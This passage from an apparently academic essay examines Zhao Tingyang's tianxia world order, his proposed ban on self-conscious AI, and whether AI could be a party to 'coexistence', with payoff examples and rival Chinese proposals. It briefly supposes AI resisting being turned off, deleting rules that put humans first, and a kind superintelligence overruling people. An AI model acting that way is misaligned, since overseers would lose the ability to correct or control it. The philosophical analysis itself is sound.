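Zhao replies that tianxia has no place for a king, because "the system itself is king". He compares it to Switzerland, where several language groups live together and the central government mostly coordinates, under a president whom some citizens can't name. Tianxia would adopt good values from any culture, not only from China. In 2024 he called the fear of a China-centred system "completely unfounded" and argued that hegemony now defeats itself by provoking resistance. Xu (2013), in *Is Zhao's Tianxia System Misunderstood?*, also defends Zhao,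 arguing that many of his critics describe his theory inaccurately.

These replies clarify Zhao's intentions, but Callahan was writing about likely effects. The Swiss comparison supports Debray more than Zhao. Modern Switzerland came out of a short civil war in 1847, and its central government has an army, courts and binding laws, however modest its president may be. A world authority that could stop any laboratory in any country would need inspectors everywhere and the power to overrule the strongest governments. Whoever controlled it would in effect control the world's AI. Zhao's ban therefore requires the kind of strong authority that he told his critics in Berlin he distrusts.

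The Zhou had the opposite problem, because its centre was too weak to have enforced a ban on anything. According to the *Rites of Zhou*, an idealised account that most scholars date to centuries after the dynasty's founding, the king had six armies and a large state had three, so two large states together could match him. In 771 BC a discontented lord and his allies from beyond the frontier killed the king. Later kings had little real power, and the states fought one another until the state of Qin conquered the rest in 221 BC.

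Hopwood-Phillips (2025), in *Why “All Under Heaven” is Wrong*, is much harsher. He reviews Zhao's book on how China grew and considers tianxia a defence of Chinese exceptionalism, which China's leaders have taken up in slogans such as "all under heaven as one family". He also writes that Zhao won't admit that a China-centred, authoritarian world order would be terrible, but he quotes nothing from Zhao in support. His better objection is that tianxia did not make changes of power peaceful, since the Mongols and the Manchus each needed decades of war to take over China.

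Zhao said in the 2024 interview that he is interested only in what the concept of tianxia could mean today, not in historical ideas about it. Mistakes about ancient China therefore wouldn't undermine his proposal, but he also can't use ancient China as evidence that it would work.

### Getting there before superintelligence

According to The China Story's *Tianxia 天下*, even some of Zhao's Chinese supporters call the idea beautiful but utopian, with no practical way to achieve it. The Zhou example does not provide one, because the Zhou founded their order by winning a war. Zhao agrees that the conditions for a Tianxia system do not exist today. But to prevent a dangerous superintelligence, the system would have to exist before one arrives, and Zhao has no timetable.

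Zhao's proposal for safe AI relies on tianxia to restrain technology, but he also thinks tianxia will need AI. In 2019 he told the newspaper *China Daily* that new technology could help bring tianxia about. By 2024 he was saying that the system would need the development of AI and new sources of energy such as controlled fusion.

Zhao could avoid the circle by distinguishing ordinary AI from self-conscious AI. Ordinary AI, which he regards as a tool, could help run a world tax or check that countries keep their agreements, and the resulting order could then ban self-conscious AI. This is coherent, but the tools will first belong to the states and companies that already compete with one another, so they may well strengthen the capital and power that tianxia is meant to control. The plan also works only if AI remains a tool until the new order is ready.

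International authority over AI in late 2026 is far weaker than what Zhao proposes. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes the founding agreement of a body in Shanghai for cooperation and global governance. China had proposed the body a year earlier, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). Neither account mentions a power to stop a project. The European Union's AI Act is binding but regional. The British Prime Minister's Office hopes to use the "Manchester Compact" to secure human control, disclosure of risks and independent checks during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, but the compact is still a proposal.

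## Does the ontology of coexistence include AI?

Zhao's proposed ban and his world order both treat AI as something people must control together. His ontology is less clear about whether AI can also be a party to coexistence, because it defines the parties to a relation by what they do to and for each other, and machines now do many things to and for people. It allows two readings. On the human-only reading, coexistence is a relation among people, and AI is a danger they face together. On the open reading, an AI that acts and responds to others is itself a party to coexistence.

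### The human-only reading

Zhao set out the ontology in his 2012 paper, which is about the world that humans make and are responsible for. He writes that to bring about a factum is to create a relationship "between people". He calls his view a "radical humanism", in which the human world is its own purpose and needs no religion to justify it.

Zhao puts the heart before the mind. By "heart" he means a mixture of spirit, values, faith and feelings, and he thinks a mind without a heart would be indifferent, inhuman and cut off from life. If human relations connect hearts, a machine that only reasons has no part in them, however well it reasons. Zhao also ties being human to obligations that a calculator does not have, such as helping people in difficulty and repaying those who have helped unselfishly.

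Zhao's worry that machines will estrange people from one another also supports this reading. He would have less reason to worry if being served by a machine were a way of coexisting, because people would only be exchanging one partner for another.

Still, Zhao published this paper years before his essays on AI, and a paper about the human world naturally mentions only humans. That doesn't mean nothing else could ever take part.

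### The open reading

In Zhao's formula xRy, the relation R determines who x and y are, and biology isn't part of the formula. He adds that nothing in the world of facta has an "absolute essence" and that a person "does rather than is". Since he denies essences, he can't easily exclude machines for lacking a human one. Even the passage on obligations supports reading his ontology as open to AI, because Zhao equates humanity with culture rather than human nature. On that view, a creature becomes human by taking on obligations, whatever it was at birth.

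The formula alone would count too many things as parties to coexistence. A river makes somebody a ferryman, but nobody considers the river a party. Zhao must also require that a party act intentionally, so that others can ask why it acted. Today's chatbots are a hard case because they answer people, refuse some requests and change what people do next, but Zhao could attribute all this to the companies that train them and the people who use them.

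Zhao couldn't say the same of a self-conscious AI, which by Zhou's account of Zhao's view would have both subjectivity and free will. Such a machine would make facta in Zhao's sense, and people would have to respond to them. Its free will would therefore make it a party to coexistence as well as a danger.

A defender of the human-only reading could reply that an AI would still have no heart. Wang and Ma (2023), in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, offer a reason to doubt this based on functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by its causal role and not by what it is made of. If pain is whatever state is caused by injury and leads to avoidance, a suitable computer could be in pain. Many philosophers reject functionalism, because a state might play this role without feeling like anything. But Zhao brings in the heart mainly to explain why people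 who understand each other may still refuse to accept each other. An AI that understood people perfectly and refused to accept them would pose the same problem, whether or not it had feelings.

For self-conscious AI, the open reading therefore follows better from Zhao's ontology, while the human-only reading suits AI that is still a tool. Neither reading implies that people should welcome a self-conscious AI, since enemies coexist too. Zhao can consistently hold that such an AI would be a party to coexistence and that nobody should build one.

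### What "bi-subjectivity" might mean

The title of the English edition of Zhao's essays, *The Future of Bi-Subjectivities*, seems to support the open reading, and its subtitle, *When AI Speaks Its Mind*, suggests that AI is the second subject. But the word "bi-subjectivities" appears in none of the nine chapter titles, and the title alone doesn't show whether the two subjects would be partners or rivals.

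The publisher's longer description of the book doesn't define the word either. Its two political forecasts are a high likelihood of a new despotism in which "service is power" and a less than 50 percent chance that civilisation will regress. Both are dangers to people, which fits the human-only reading. The description also presents Zhao's "verb philosophy" as a possible key to AI that has a model of the world or a body. If to be is to do, helping machines act in the world brings them closer to being someone.

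*The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xia, 2025) provides better evidence. It notes that Zhao developed the concept of "trans-subjectivity" (跨主体性) to describe communication between cultural communities and then applied it to AI agents. This suggests that Zhao is willing to think about an AI somewhat as he thinks about a foreign culture, which a Tianxia system would include. But he also holds that communication doesn't guarantee acceptance, so the comparison doesn't show that he expects humans and AI to get along.

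*Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm* (Sun and Wang 2026), a Chinese proposal, calls for a "human-AI dual-subject" structure in which AI is an equal party to dialogue, but it limits this equality to the level of ideas. Each AI would have a finite life, with its performance declining until it stopped working, and designers would cap its abilities, computing power and social influence. An AI could therefore be a subject in this sense and remain under strict human control.

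### The four principles applied to AI

Zhao's four principles for the best form of coexistence provide another test of whether a self-conscious AI would fit. The test is this reference's own and assumes that such an AI already exists.

The principle of including all peoples might cover AI, even though a single AI is not a people. Zhao expects a self-conscious AI to have its own language, and thousands of copies sharing a language and a history would have something close to a culture. If the principle doesn't cover them, a system that is supposed to have no outsiders will exclude a very powerful group. Zhao could answer that his ban would keep such AIs from being created, and nobody suffers discrimination by never coming into existence. This is a good answer, but it leaves open how to treat them if the ban fails.

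Obligations raise a different difficulty. An AI could help people in trouble and remember who had helped it, but it might not owe its makers much gratitude, because Zhao reserves gratitude for unselfish help and companies build AI to sell it. As for what people would owe the AI, Zhao insists that rights and obligations must be either both unconditional or both conditional. Requiring an AI always to obey while giving it no rights would violate this rule.

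Zhao's Berlin proposal is to grant all rights in advance and withdraw them only after a violation. This is safe with infants, but a superintelligence's first violation might do so much damage that nobody would be left to withdraw its rights.

Zhao's destruct mechanism fails the principle of no negative retribution. If AIs adopted the rule behind it, "destroy any being that tries to rewrite its own program", they might kill people for editing their genes or even for changing their moral beliefs. The rule would then harm the people who introduced it.

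Zhao could propose a narrower rule under which makers may build limits into a machine before it becomes a subject. AIs that adopted this rule would limit only the machines they built, and people would be safe. The verdict so depends on the rule's wording, which is much the same weakness that Zhao found in Kant's test. The narrower wording also fits his mechanism badly, because the mechanism acts when the AI tries to remake its own rules, which for Zhao is when it becomes a subject.

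The finite life that Sun and Wang propose does a little better, because people die too. But no other species decides when.

### When people have nothing to offer

The remaining principle, universal benefit, requires Confucian Improvement, which the two neighbours in the earlier example achieved by splitting the total. With the same numbers, suppose one neighbour is a superintelligence and people can supply nothing it values. If the AI helps a person, it loses 2 and the person gains 5. If the person helps, the person loses 2 and the AI gains 0. The two can no longer split the total, because the AI has no use for the things that make up the person's 5. The AI is always better off by 2 if it doesn't help, and Confucian Improvement fails.

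The table shows the result of one act of help by the AI under this arrangement and three others.

| Arrangement | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| People have nothing the AI values | 5 | −2 |
| An authority fines the AI 3 if it refuses | 5 | −2 |
| The person must hand over 3.5 in something the AI needs | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| The AI counts half the person's gain as its own | 5 | 0.5 |

With the fine, the AI's best choice is to help, because losing 2 is better than losing 3. But the AI still loses whenever the person gains, so this is forced labour and not Confucian Improvement. The fine also requires an authority strong enough to collect it from a superintelligence.

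Handing over 3.5 works only if the AI depends on people for something, such as electricity or repairs. It also requires enforcement, as it did between the neighbours. The arrangement would end once the AI could make what it needed or take it by force.

An AI that cares enough about people needs neither payment nor enforcement to help them. Let w be the weight it gives to a person's gain compared with its own. Helping is then worth 5w − 2 to the AI, which is positive if w is greater than 0.4. At w = 0.5 the AI gains 0.5 by helping, whatever the person does in return, because it gains whenever the person does well. The person has a reason to keep the AI in good condition, since they would lose 5 without its help.

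Zhao has the most reason to distrust this arrangement, because he fears an AI that learns human values, and he prefers one without desires. But an AI without desires can't benefit or lose, so Confucian Improvement can't apply to it, and it can't coexist with people on Zhao's own terms.

Zhao could narrow his objection. The AI in the example has to value people's welfare, and it can do so without learning envy or the love of prestige. But it is hard to decide what counts as a person's gain. An AI with a high w and firm opinions about what is good for people might constantly overrule them, and Zhao considers rule by a kind superintelligence a disaster too.

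### Partners, companions and servants

Xia's proposal, "value symbiosis", combines dependence with care. He argues that value alignment, the attempt to make AI act on human values, can't fully succeed because people learn much of their common sense through their bodies and never write it down. Models trained largely on text have since become much better at guessing what people mean, which weakens this premise. Xia thinks a machine would understand what matters only if it had a fragile body and had to keep itself going. But it would then have its own values, which might be hostile to people.

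Xia therefore proposes two principles, mutual benefit and mutual recognition. Under mutual benefit, which is very close to Confucian Improvement, each side treats the other's flourishing as a condition of its own. Humans and machines would occupy separate niches, with machines perhaps preferring deserts and doing the heavy labour while people wrote poetry and did philosophy. Their skills would be complementary, with machines processing data and people generating the electricity the machines ran on. Under mutual recognition, each side would value the other for its own sake. This second principle is needed because people fight over status and beliefs even when their material needs are met.

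Xia's proposal conflicts with Zhao's call for boundless energy because Xia wants AI to keep depending on people for its energy. The reworked example supports Xia on this point.

A fragile body would also give AI the weakness that Zhao calls humanity's "ontological luck", but a machine with something to lose has a reason to resist being turned off. Xia also says that designers can't install values in a machine that forms its own, yet his plan requires them to make it prefer deserts and never become more general than humans.

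Wang and Ma use evolution and game theory to contrast two future societies. In a society with room for only one kind of advanced intelligence, each new kind destroys and replaces the last, and one side's gain is the other's loss. In a society of several kinds, which might include enhanced humans, robots, swarms and virtual beings, cooperation creates gains for everyone. They want people to aim for the second and to give up the idea that AI must only obey.

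Wang and Ma don't work out payoffs, and a positive total isn't enough. In the example above, the AI's help raises the total by 3 even when people have nothing to offer, but the AI still has no reason to help. As a remedy, they suggest giving AI compassion as early as possible, along with as much human wisdom and consciousness as possible. Zhao would object strongly to this, though he would welcome their call for a global organisation to develop the ethics of technology.

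They also argue that a self-conscious AI could acquire moral status by declaring that it has this status, as they think humans did. They draw on the American philosopher John Searle, who held that declarations create statuses such as being president. But such declarations work only if other people accept them, so a man can't become president of France just by declaring himself president. Zhao's ontology is more accurate here, because it holds that who somebody is depends on how others respond.

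Zhao's alarm about AI is less typical of Chinese philosophy than his use of Confucian ideas might suggest. Song's *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* gives three reasons why some Chinese philosophers worry less than Western ones about AI destroying humanity. Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism don't place humans above everything else, they treat change as normal, and they teach people to look for faults in themselves first. Daoist stories are full of immortals, so a superintelligence could be one more superior being. Some Confucian and Daoist scholars have considered treating AIs as companions or friends.

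Zhao agrees with Song that individualism and zero-sum competition are much of the problem, but differs on the place of humans, calling his own view a radical humanism. Song finds in the *Book of Changes* a reason to accept uncertainty, while Zhao finds in it a reason to forbid technologies that could end human life. Zhao's caution seems wiser, because a tradition of living with change is little help if nobody survives. Song also reports that many of the calmer philosophers don't believe machines will become more intelligent than people, so their calm is justified only if that prediction is right.

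Another chapter in *Intelligence and Wisdom*, the Berggruen collection that contains Zhao's essay on technology, proposes a relationship with AI that falls between partnership and control. It argues that AI is ending humanity's claim to be unique, but that people should still develop AI to serve human purposes. Advanced AI would have to benefit humanity first and follow rules based on that aim. The chapter draws on the Confucian idea of graded love, in which people owe most to their family, less to other people and least to things. On this view, AIs could be moral agents, and people could care about them, without AIs and humans being equals.

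This would allow AI into coexistence at a lower rank, which suits present systems fairly well. Zhao would object to applying it to a self-conscious AI for two reasons. He expects such an AI to delete any rule that puts humans first, and he holds that rights and obligations must match, which rules out making it a permanent servant.
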